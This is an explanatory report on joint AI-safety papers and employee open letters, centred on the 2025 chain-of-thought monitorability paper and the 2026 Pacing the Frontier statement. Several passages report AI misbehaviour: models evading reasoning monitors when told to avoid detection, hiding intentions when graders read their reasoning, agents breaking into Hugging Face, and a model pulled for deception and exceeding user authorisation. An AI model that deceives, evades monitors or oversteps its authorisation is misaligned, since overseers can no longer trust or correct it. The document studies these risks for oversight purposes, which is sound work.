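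The organisers first said that most of the people they had contacted were very interested, but that many had checked with their organisations and found that they could not share their positions publicly. When a reader asked which organisations had refused, the organisers admitted that they had overgeneralised. They said that people at the two funders and MIRI had not been interested in a discussion at the time. Anthropic's staff had told them that the company was very strict about public communications and very wary of bad publicity, so they did not participate.

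Anthropic is therefore the only employer that was clearly an obstacle in this case. Outsiders can conclude little from a missing name. A company's staff may be absent because their employer refused, they were not interested, or nobody asked them. A joint paper may be easier to approve than a discussion, since the company's lawyers can read the final text in advance.

Brundage treats approval as part of the core group's regular work, particularly for policy claims and recommendations. Organisers should not make publication depend on every company's approval, because even likely approvals can fail to line up. If six companies decide independently and each has an 80 percent chance of letting its staff sign, the chance that all six agree is only about 26 percent, but the chance that at least three agree is about 98 percent. Organisers can decide in advance which companies are essential and publish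 without the others if necessary.

A disclaimer makes approval easier. Brundage suggests considering a first-page footnote that distances the authors' employers from the paper's bolder claims. He jokes that one such footnote, reused in several large papers, avoided "a thousand conversations with Legal". The footnote gives an employer what he calls "some plausible deniability" if the paper causes controversy, but it also makes the paper a weaker signal to rivals. If Google DeepMind can truthfully say that its employees were speaking only for themselves, OpenAI has little reason to treat their signatures as a promise.

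### Authors or endorsers

An endorser publicly supports a paper without being one of its authors. Brundage would make someone an author only if they had contributed materially, at least by giving substantive feedback, because crediting non-contributors as authors demoralises the people who did the work. A famous scientist who has time to read the paper but not to improve it can therefore endorse it but should not be listed as an author.

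Company researchers who co-write a position paper can change its text. They know which recommendations their colleagues could carry out, and they may later defend the paper inside the company because it is partly theirs. They can also weaken a recommendation that would be inconvenient for their employer. Endorsers usually accept or decline a finished text, which leaves organisers in control of the wording but gives endorsers less reason to promote it.

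An endorsement may also be a clearer sign of agreement than authorship. In a paper with dozens of authors, someone who worked on one section might have doubts about another, whereas an endorser's only role is to support the paper. Organisers who want both practical advice and well-known names can list both authors and endorsers, as a 2025 paper on AI reasoning does.

### The 2025 paper on chains of thought

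Reasoning models, which include most of the strongest AI systems, write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) argued that this text gives companies an unusual chance to catch misbehaviour, and that they could easily lose it. A monitor, typically another AI model, reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. For example, if an AI agent writes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", it has probably fallen for a malicious instruction planted on the page, and the monitor could block the payment.

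The argument depends on the design of the transformer, which nearly all frontier models use. A transformer produces each new word or part of a word by sending information through a fixed stack of layers, only from earlier layers to later ones. To run an intermediate result through the stack again, the model has to write it down and read it back. A task that needs enough successive steps therefore forces the model to use its chain of thought as working memory.

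The authors thought people could generally understand this text because models learn to write from human language. They added that models often reason in writing even when they do not need to, although this habit is less reliable. They did not claim that the text fully records how a model reaches its decision, and they recommended monitoring it only in addition to other safety methods.

Several ordinary development choices could make a model's written reasoning less useful. If companies train models much more heavily on whether their final answers are correct, the models may drift away from readable English. If companies reward reasoning for looking good, it may stop reflecting how the model decides. New designs could also let a model do more of its reasoning internally. Some of these choices might make models cheaper or more capable, so a company that avoids them could fall behind a rival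 that does not.

Of the 41 authors, 23 worked at four frontier AI companies: 11 at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one at Meta. Six more worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, including Tomek Korbak, one of the two lead authors. The others came from nonprofits, universities and other AI companies, but none came from xAI. Senior company authors included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. With about 15 institutions, the paper is large enough to meet Brundage's definition of a megapaper, but it represents far fewer than ten disciplines because nearly all the authors are AI researchers.

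Four people signed as "expert endorsers": Geoffrey Hinton, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, John Schulman of the AI start-up Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever of another AI start-up, Safe Superintelligence. Schulman and Sutskever had both helped found OpenAI. In a note on the first page, Korbak and colleagues say that they speak for themselves and that their employers may not agree.

The authors recommended that frontier developers do three things:

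1. Develop effective evaluations of how monitorable a chain of thought is, and converge on standard ones.
2. Once credible evaluations exist, run them periodically and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the safety reports that companies release with new models.
3. Consider the scores, alongside other evidence, when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

They gave three examples of such decisions. A company might consider whether to go ahead with a new design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and explain its choice in the system card if it releases the model. It might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declined during training. Or it might accept a small decline if the model's behaviour showed a large improvement as a result.

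These recommendations are easy to accept. They have no deadline, and the second applies only once "credible" evaluations exist and stops applying if they turn out to have no safety value. A company could follow the third and still release a model that nobody can monitor, as long as it considered the matter first. The paper also takes no position on whether companies should show users the full reasoning, because public scrutiny might push companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

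The authors avoided firmer language because they thought a strict promise to preserve today's chains of thought might rule out better safety methods, including some that directly train a model's reasoning. One commenter on the announcement approved of this caution, arguing that companies tend to cross safety lines once doing so makes their models more capable. Another replied that such lines are worth defending even if companies eventually cross them. A third said the paper created common knowledge of the danger but did not "commit anyone to anything". Common knowledge is useful in an assurance game because each company learns that its rivals see the problem, but it still doesn't learn what they will do.

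### What the companies did next

OpenAI took up the first recommendation by building a set of tests, which it described in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. It also used the tests to study how monitorability changes with more training and more time to reason.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended four norms on the subject. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) cites Korbak and colleagues and repeats much of their advice, including publishing test results and using them in development decisions. The Forum went further by asking developers to prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and to prefer designs that need written reasoning until other methods offer a similar view of what a model is doing. It qualified both requests with "all else equal", and added that other considerations could override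 its advice. No company promised in the brief to follow the norms.

System cards changed too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, was the first model whose system card showed how much a monitor benefits from reading the chain of thought. The card also scored how well the model can deliberately control what it writes while reasoning. A low score is reassuring because a model with little control would find it hard to disguise its thinking. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in controlling its reasoning only 0.3 percent of the time when that reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed the discussion of monitorability in system cards from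 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Outside researchers then checked what the three companies were disclosing. Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest wrote the July 2026 version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They found that each item they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company, but no company had disclosed them all. Davies and Theo Bearman updated the audit in November, using disclosures up to mid-October.

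Davies and Bearman looked for five kinds of information. The first three were whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, whether people can read the reasoning, and whether it reflects what the model computed. The other two were how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor and how much better a monitor performs with the reasoning than without it. All three companies received full marks for the last item and partial marks for the other four.

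A partial mark could mean that a company tested only one type of task, or published its results in a research paper instead of a system card. The companies also define and measure these things differently, so outsiders cannot use the results to tell whose models are easiest to monitor. The audit depends mostly on what the companies reported about themselves, so Davies and Bearman want embedded evaluators or an independent organisation to repeat it with deeper access.

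Davies and Guest made the 2025 recommendations easier to check. They began with 21 possible disclosures and scored each on how informative it was, how easily outsiders could verify it, and how willing companies would be to provide it, among other criteria. They also consulted about ten researchers, some of them at frontier companies, who advised them not to require particular tests. Leaving the tests unspecified lets companies use better methods as they appear, but makes companies harder to compare.

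### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, the monitors sometimes missed what it did. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, but still called preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research.

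OpenAI had followed the second recommendation, and its reputation suffered somewhat as a result. US senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Altman about the model, and journalists questioned whether people could control it. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released Astra anyway, and they conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed the third recommendation. It had measured Astra's monitorability and weighed this against other evidence, which is all that Korbak and colleagues requested. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. But no company has publicly reported cancelling a model because its reasoning was too hard to monitor. When OpenAI shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited deception and a tendency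 to go beyond what users had authorised.

Press reports also suggested that Astra uses a new design that lets it do more reasoning internally, although it still writes a chain of thought. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. The 2025 paper had suggested that a company that chooses a design without a monitorable chain of thought explain why in the system card. Without details of Astra's design, outsiders can't tell how close it comes to such a design.

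Other companies reported signs of the same trend. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier Mythos model. On 2 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening in its own tests. The companies are therefore disclosing more about monitorability as it declines.

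The decline may continue. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), researchers including Pachocki and Korbak, who had joined OpenAI by then, examined how different stages of development affect two rough indicators of monitorability. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If they are right, preserving monitorability may require companies to give up some capability, which the 2025 authors did not ask them to promise.

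### Keeping reasoning away from graders

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which automated graders score a model's work and the model learns to score higher. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under them, graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, the model might learn to leave that out and cheat anyway.

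Companies can accidentally break a rule against grading chains of thought in training. OpenAI has disclosed that graders read chains of thought in some training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* calls the disclosure bad news but mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. An outsider would probably never have discovered the mistake, so a rival relying on a promise to follow the rule would need either inspections or a great deal of trust.

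Korbak and colleagues discussed the danger of training on chains of thought, but avoiding such training was not one of their three recommendations. OpenAI's guideline is closer to the Forum's norm than to their paper, and firmer than both.

The table shows how far the three companies in the audit had adopted the original recommendations by early December 2026.

| Recommendation from 2025 | What companies did | What is missing |
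|---|---|---|
| Develop evaluations and converge on standard ones | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run tests | No common test that allows comparison between companies |
| Publish results in system cards | All three publish some results | Full disclosure on only one of the audit's five items |
| Consider the scores in training and deployment decisions | OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability at both stages | No known case in which a poor score stopped a release |

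### How much credit the paper deserves

The companies were already working on the problem before July 2025. That March, nine OpenAI researchers warned in a study that penalising a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, and five of them later signed the joint paper. Google DeepMind researchers published a study of monitoring about a week before the joint paper came out, and three of them signed that paper too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might well have developed and published their tests without a joint paper, since the people who signed it were already doing the work.

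There is better evidence that the paper influenced later proposals. The Forum cited it when recommending norms to the industry. A group including Guest built on it in a September 2025 paper about policy options, as one member explained in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*. Guest then co-wrote the audit, which also cites the joint paper. The joint paper seems to have given these people an agreed statement of the problem to turn into more specific requests.

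Three people who signed the milder 2025 paper have since asked companies for more. Davies and Bearman describe a September 2026 proposal by one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, and two colleagues. It asks companies to report how much computation their models can do without readable intermediate steps, and to let outsiders verify the figure. The other two, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, want companies that move away from written reasoning to show that monitorability has not suffered. This sequence fits Hubinger's advice to begin with small agreements, but the deterioration in monitorability could equally explain the tougher requests.

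OpenAI has also begun to ask its rivals for a commitment. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal builds on an essay that Pachocki published eight days earlier. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and co-wrote the 2025 joint paper, so he is a link between the paper and the company's decisions, but his involvement does not show that the paper changed his mind.

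A comparison with other companies might help settle the question. Only one Meta employee and nobody from xAI signed the paper, and the audit left out both companies. If Meta and xAI disclosed as much as the other three, the paper would look less important. If they disclosed much less, it would still be unclear whether signing had made the difference, because companies that already cared about monitorability were probably more likely to have staff who signed.

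### Two other joint papers

An earlier joint paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, was followed by action closer to what it requested. Its 21 authors, led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the paper, published in May 2023, they wanted developers to test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone acquire weapons, and whether it is inclined to use them to cause harm. They also urged frontier companies to write internal policies for running these tests, reporting the results and responding to them.

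Such a policy is very close to what people now call a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. The 2023 authors got the type of document they had asked for, though publishing a framework doesn't show that a company has followed it.

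The paper was not the only reason companies published safety frameworks. Outside evaluators had already tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Some of the paper's authors could also act on their own advice. Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, and Allan Dafoe later helped to introduce Google DeepMind's framework. The request was also practical, because publishing a framework takes little effort and anyone can see whether a company has done it. Outsiders cannot as easily check how much weight a company's managers gave to a monitorability score.

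On 28 September 2026, 22 authors published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability that might follow from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that they included key people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They warned that recursive self-improvement might begin soon and that people could lose control over the future, and they called on the government to quickly gain insight into the situation.

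A company may find it easier to let its staff sign a request to the government than one that asks the company itself to slow down. But officials cannot learn much about automated research without information from the companies, so the companies would eventually have to disclose some. A checkable version of the request might require each company to send a named agency a monthly estimate of how much of its AI research its own models carry out.

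If the government starts to collect such information, it will be hard to tell how much the paper contributed. OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra at about the same time, and Mowshowitz also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027. Company authors who want to show that their paper made a difference could ask their own employers to publish the same estimates first.

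## Gathering signatures from employees

An open letter can gather a thousand signatures, while a position paper usually has a few dozen, because the letter is short enough for everyone to read and takes only minutes to sign. Many well-known letters about AI have relied on the signatures of famous professors. Employees' signatures matter for different reasons, because employees know more than outsiders, can quit, and work for the companies that would have to trust each other.

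### What employees add

Employees know how capable their company's unreleased models are and how much of its research those models already do. In April 2026, about 600 Google employees urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. They wrote that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). Confidentiality agreements limit how much employees' knowledge helps, because an employee can usually say that she is worried but cannot publish the test results that worry her, so the public has to take her word for it.

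Employees can also resign and may take their skills to a rival, so a company has more to lose from their disapproval than from a professor's. Even one departure can attract attention. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, quit in September 2026 and called for a pause in development. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for a slowdown themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), although the summer's security incidents had given them other reasons to do so.

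A letter signed by employees of several companies also shows each company that people at its rivals share its concerns. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models for purposes Anthropic had refused to allow, including mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with a letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*, which used the reasoning of an assurance game. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

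Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 900 people signed. Some employees of rival companies also backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. But OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Google did the same in April. The employees had learned the views of their counterparts at other companies, but the executives who negotiated the contracts had made no promises to each other.

### Verification, anonymity and risk

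A few fake names can discredit a whole letter, so organisers have to check that signatories work where they claim to. They usually do this by sending a link to each person's work email address. The Center for AI Safety used this method for its 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and volunteers still had to decide which names were prominent enough to publish. But an employer may be able to read work email, so someone who wants to stay anonymous might prefer to show an organiser a staff badge over a video call.

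Organisers can verify a name without publishing it. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that about half of the first 450 signatories of *We Will Not Be Divided* stayed anonymous, though the organisers had verified all of them as current employees. More than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees signed a 2025 letter criticising the company's approach to AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). An anonymous list shows how widespread a concern is, but readers can't tell whether the signatories include anyone who works on the most advanced models or has influence over management.

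Anonymity matters because a company can dismiss an employee and give a reason that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before 8 October 2026: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on chains of thought. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and gave him nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang warning former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

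OpenAI gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI also denied that it dismisses anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders do not have the evidence to choose between these accounts.

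Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, but there is no evidence that this contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI itself had endorsed the statement. The case may matter more to people who negotiate between companies than to those who only sign letters. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on preserving the ability to monitor AI. The researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Anyone who does such work has to share some information with outsiders, and their employer can decide afterwards that they shared too much.

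Companies can also make it harder for employees to organise. One person told Fortune (2026) that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after a staff revolt in 2018. Advocates may therefore need contacts in each company before they have a text to circulate.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

The largest cross-company letter so far appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control, and that society may need time to respond. It adds that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not yet exist. It therefore asks the US government to support international work on the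 technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they leave open what the tools might be. Governance tools could include a treaty or an agency with the power to inspect data centres. One technical possibility comes from research that Zvi Mowshowitz cites in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, his analysis of the statement. If a company reports enough detail about a computation, someone else can repeat it and get exactly the same internal numbers. An inspector might use this to check whether the company's chips were doing what it claimed.

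The statement specifies who should act and what they should do, but it sets no deadline and no test for whether they have done it. A single research grant or a round of talks might count as "support". The statement also requires almost nothing of the signatories' employers, which helps to explain why two of them endorsed it.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI helped shape its wording. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies after it went live. Anthropic's endorsement was plain, while OpenAI wrote more cautiously that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to *Employees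 at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

OpenAI's involvement makes its employees' signatures weaker evidence of independent concern, but it may reassure a rival. Anthropic learns more about OpenAI's intentions from a text OpenAI's management helped draft than from one its researchers wrote without permission.

### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatures by the evening of its launch and 1,171 the next day. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 when he wrote about it that day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found 1,324 on 2 August. The total grew by about 17 percent in five days. Most of the signatures appeared on the first day, probably because organisers had collected them privately. Collecting signatures privately protects early signatories, since nobody has to be the first public name on the list.

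On launch day, a GitHub user saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026). It contains 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, so about 76 percent gave their names, a much higher share than in the early count for *We Will Not Be Divided*. Unlike the Google and OpenAI employees who signed that letter, these signatories were not criticising their employers. A junior researcher at Anthropic could also see that Amodei had signed. Anonymous entries still show the employer, so readers can count support by company.

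Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed, using slightly later counts than those in the saved list. The table combines his estimates with the counts from the saved list.

| Employer | Signatures in the saved list | Share of all signatures | Trask's estimate of share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
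| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | None |
| Others | 18 | 2% | None |

Trask took his staff numbers from LinkedIn, which leaves out employees who never joined the site and includes some who have left the company but not updated their profiles. His figure of 10,219 for "Google / DeepMind" is far below Google's total workforce, yet the signatories include Google employees outside DeepMind, such as a security executive in its cloud business. Google's signatories would make up about 0.1% of that total workforce. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count someone twice if the name appears in both the job title and the employer field.

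These problems weaken some of his comparisons more than others. OpenAI's share would equal Anthropic's only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, about a third of the 10,473 on LinkedIn. Google's share would equal OpenAI's if the relevant part of Google had about 6,000 people, which is more plausible. The estimates are therefore decent evidence that support was most common at Anthropic, but weak evidence that it was more common at OpenAI than at Google.

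Some employees may never have seen the statement, so a low percentage of signatories does not mean that most employees disagreed with it. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior people, and the list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and several of Anthropic's founders. Amodei was the only chief executive from the five main American companies among the leading names.

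Mowshowitz also noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. If the other companies ever agree to slow down, they will need confidence in xAI too, which the statement did not give them. A senior employee's signature also did not show what the company would do. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

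### Three phrases that held the coalition together

The word "pace" appealed to people who would not have signed a call for a pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many signatories and found that they did not want a pause. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, for example, signed but opposed any attempt to stop development. The word does not specify how much AI research should slow down or who would decide, and its literal meaning would also cover a government's approval of the current speed.

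People who doubted that a slowdown would ever be necessary could accept the words "may need". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether the time would come, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Including such people meant leaving out any conditions that would trigger a slowdown. If AI systems were doing half of a company's research next year, signatories could disagree about whether the time had come without contradicting the text.

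For people who already wanted a slowdown, "the option to buy time" was a step toward one. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes that companies must coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks that the world may soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could sign beside Sawyer because the option has to exist before anyone can use it. The phrase doesn't specify who could use the option, how long it would last, or what developers would have to achieve before they resumed full speed.

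The wording also had to appeal to the government. The signatories describe their request as building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models, which Mowshowitz reads as a pitch to the White House. By then, Nolan reports, the Trump administration had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. The signatories could present international tools as an extension of what officials were already doing.

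This breadth makes the number of signatures easy to misread. More than 1,300 people supported preparing for a possible slowdown, but Gold told readers that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Organisers could reduce the confusion by adding a second, optional sentence, such as "I would support an internationally verified slowdown today", and publishing how many people agreed with each. The personal comments on the website reduced some of this confusion, but only 76 people had left one when the statement had 1,171 signatures.

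### Was the statement too mild?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was glad the statement existed but thought it played down the danger. Its opening sentence says that a better future with AI is "not guaranteed". In his view, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2 and 20 percent or above 90 percent. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

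He also disliked the statement's list of reasons for buying time. A reader might take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, as OpenAI's had just done, whereas many signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity. To him, the words "security measures" and "oversight" implied that ordinary precautions could contain AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and he considers trying to contain them that way futile. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

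Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft and liked Soares's alternative. But he believed the word "stop" would have lost many signatories, and supported the organisers' decision to leave it out. He thought the ambiguity about "emerging risks" was deliberate and correct, because people could support preparation without agreeing on how bad things might get. He argued that security measures and oversight are necessary even if they are insufficient, and that advocates can later explain why they are insufficient.

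Mowshowitz considers the statement about as strong as it could have been without losing important names. He may be right, but nobody knows how many people a stronger version would have lost. Organisers could find out by showing two versions to different groups of potential signatories before choosing one. Most advocates would probably accept losing 5 percent of the signatures to replace "pace" with "slow", but they probably would not accept losing Pachocki's signature and OpenAI's endorsement.

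Soares's strongest point is that an official who reads a calm statement may conclude that the problem is manageable and put it off. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, made a related criticism that the statement neither specified what intervention should look like nor gave lawmakers convincing evidence of the danger. Mowshowitz replied that including either in the letter would have been a serious mistake. That seems right for a text of a few sentences, but it means that advocates needed a longer document ready for officials who asked what to do next.

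### China, self-interest and "they could just stop"

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signatories had partly anticipated this by asking for an international effort instead of American restraint, and Ball suggested that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, argues in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that keeping control of AI is as much in the Chinese government's interest as anyone else's. He admits that a trustworthy agreement would be very difficult to build, though he adds that the leading Chinese companies publish their models, so others would notice if they stopped. But a company could keep publishing weaker models while secretly training a stronger one, so an agreement would still require inspections.

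Other critics suspect that established companies support safety rules to keep out competitors. O'Callahan answers that he knows some of the other signatories and believes they are sincere. This is a fair reply about motives, but sincere people can support a rule that happens to protect their employer. Whether pacing would protect the leading companies depends on its design. A limit on the largest training projects would restrict those companies, while requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would hurt small ones most.

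Companies on the other side also had commercial interests. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Microsoft led a letter defending models that anyone can download and modify. Willison counted 235 companies that signed it, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on. OpenAI signed that letter too, so its position does not fit a simple division between companies that want restrictions and companies that want openness.

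Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answer that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals and may not make anyone safer. This is a good answer for most signatories, who have no authority to stop anything. It is less satisfying from Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies. Even if he has good reason not to stop alone, he could offer to slow down if named rivals did the same, or begin designing the tools himself. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start on such mechanisms before the government got involved.

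### Letters to employers

A reader of Mowshowitz's article argued that employee letters work when they pressure the signatories' own management, and that this one would fail because it was trying to change government policy. The best-known letters to employers somewhat support his argument.

In 2018 Google had a contract with the Pentagon for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The promise was narrower than the employees had requested, because Google said it would continue to work with the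 military in other areas.

Google's promise on weapons and surveillance also didn't last. The company removed the passage in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI, according to The Next Web. No other company had made its own promise depend on Google's, so the removal didn't release any rival from a commitment. In April 2026, about 600 employees asked Pichai in a letter to refuse classified military work. Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, said the main response to employees' worries had been to encourage them to trust the company's leaders, The Next Web reports.

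OpenAI's employees had far more success in November 2023. The board, which was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, had dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed. Within two days Altman had an agreement to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Employees can therefore use their power against the people who oversee a company as well as against its chief executive.

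Thirteen people signed the letter *A Right to Warn* in June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four of the current employees signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to support an anonymous channel for raising concerns, to allow a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who speak out about risks (New York Post, 2024). Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

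No frontier company appears to have adopted the whole request. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The letter may have helped, though legislators also had other reasons for considering such protections. OpenAI says its dismissal of the three researchers was not retaliation, so a promise not to retaliate would have helped them only if someone independent could examine the evidence.

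| Letter | Addressee | What the signatories could threaten | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google's management | Bad publicity and some resignations | Contract not renewed; weapons principle lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Departure of nearly the whole workforce | Altman reinstated within days |
| *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | AI companies | Bad publicity | No known adoption of the full request |
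| Google staff, April 2026 | Google's management | Bad publicity and some resignations | Google signed the contract anyway |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | US government | Nothing | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic; little visible effect on US policy |

### Does leverage explain the results?

Leverage here means what the addressee stands to lose by refusing. It explains the OpenAI case well, since the board would have been left in charge of an almost empty company. But the letter was not the only cause of Altman's return, because investors were also pressing for it and employees had a financial interest in a planned share sale that his removal endangered. *A Right to Warn* also fits this explanation, since most of its signatories had already left their companies and could no longer threaten to resign.

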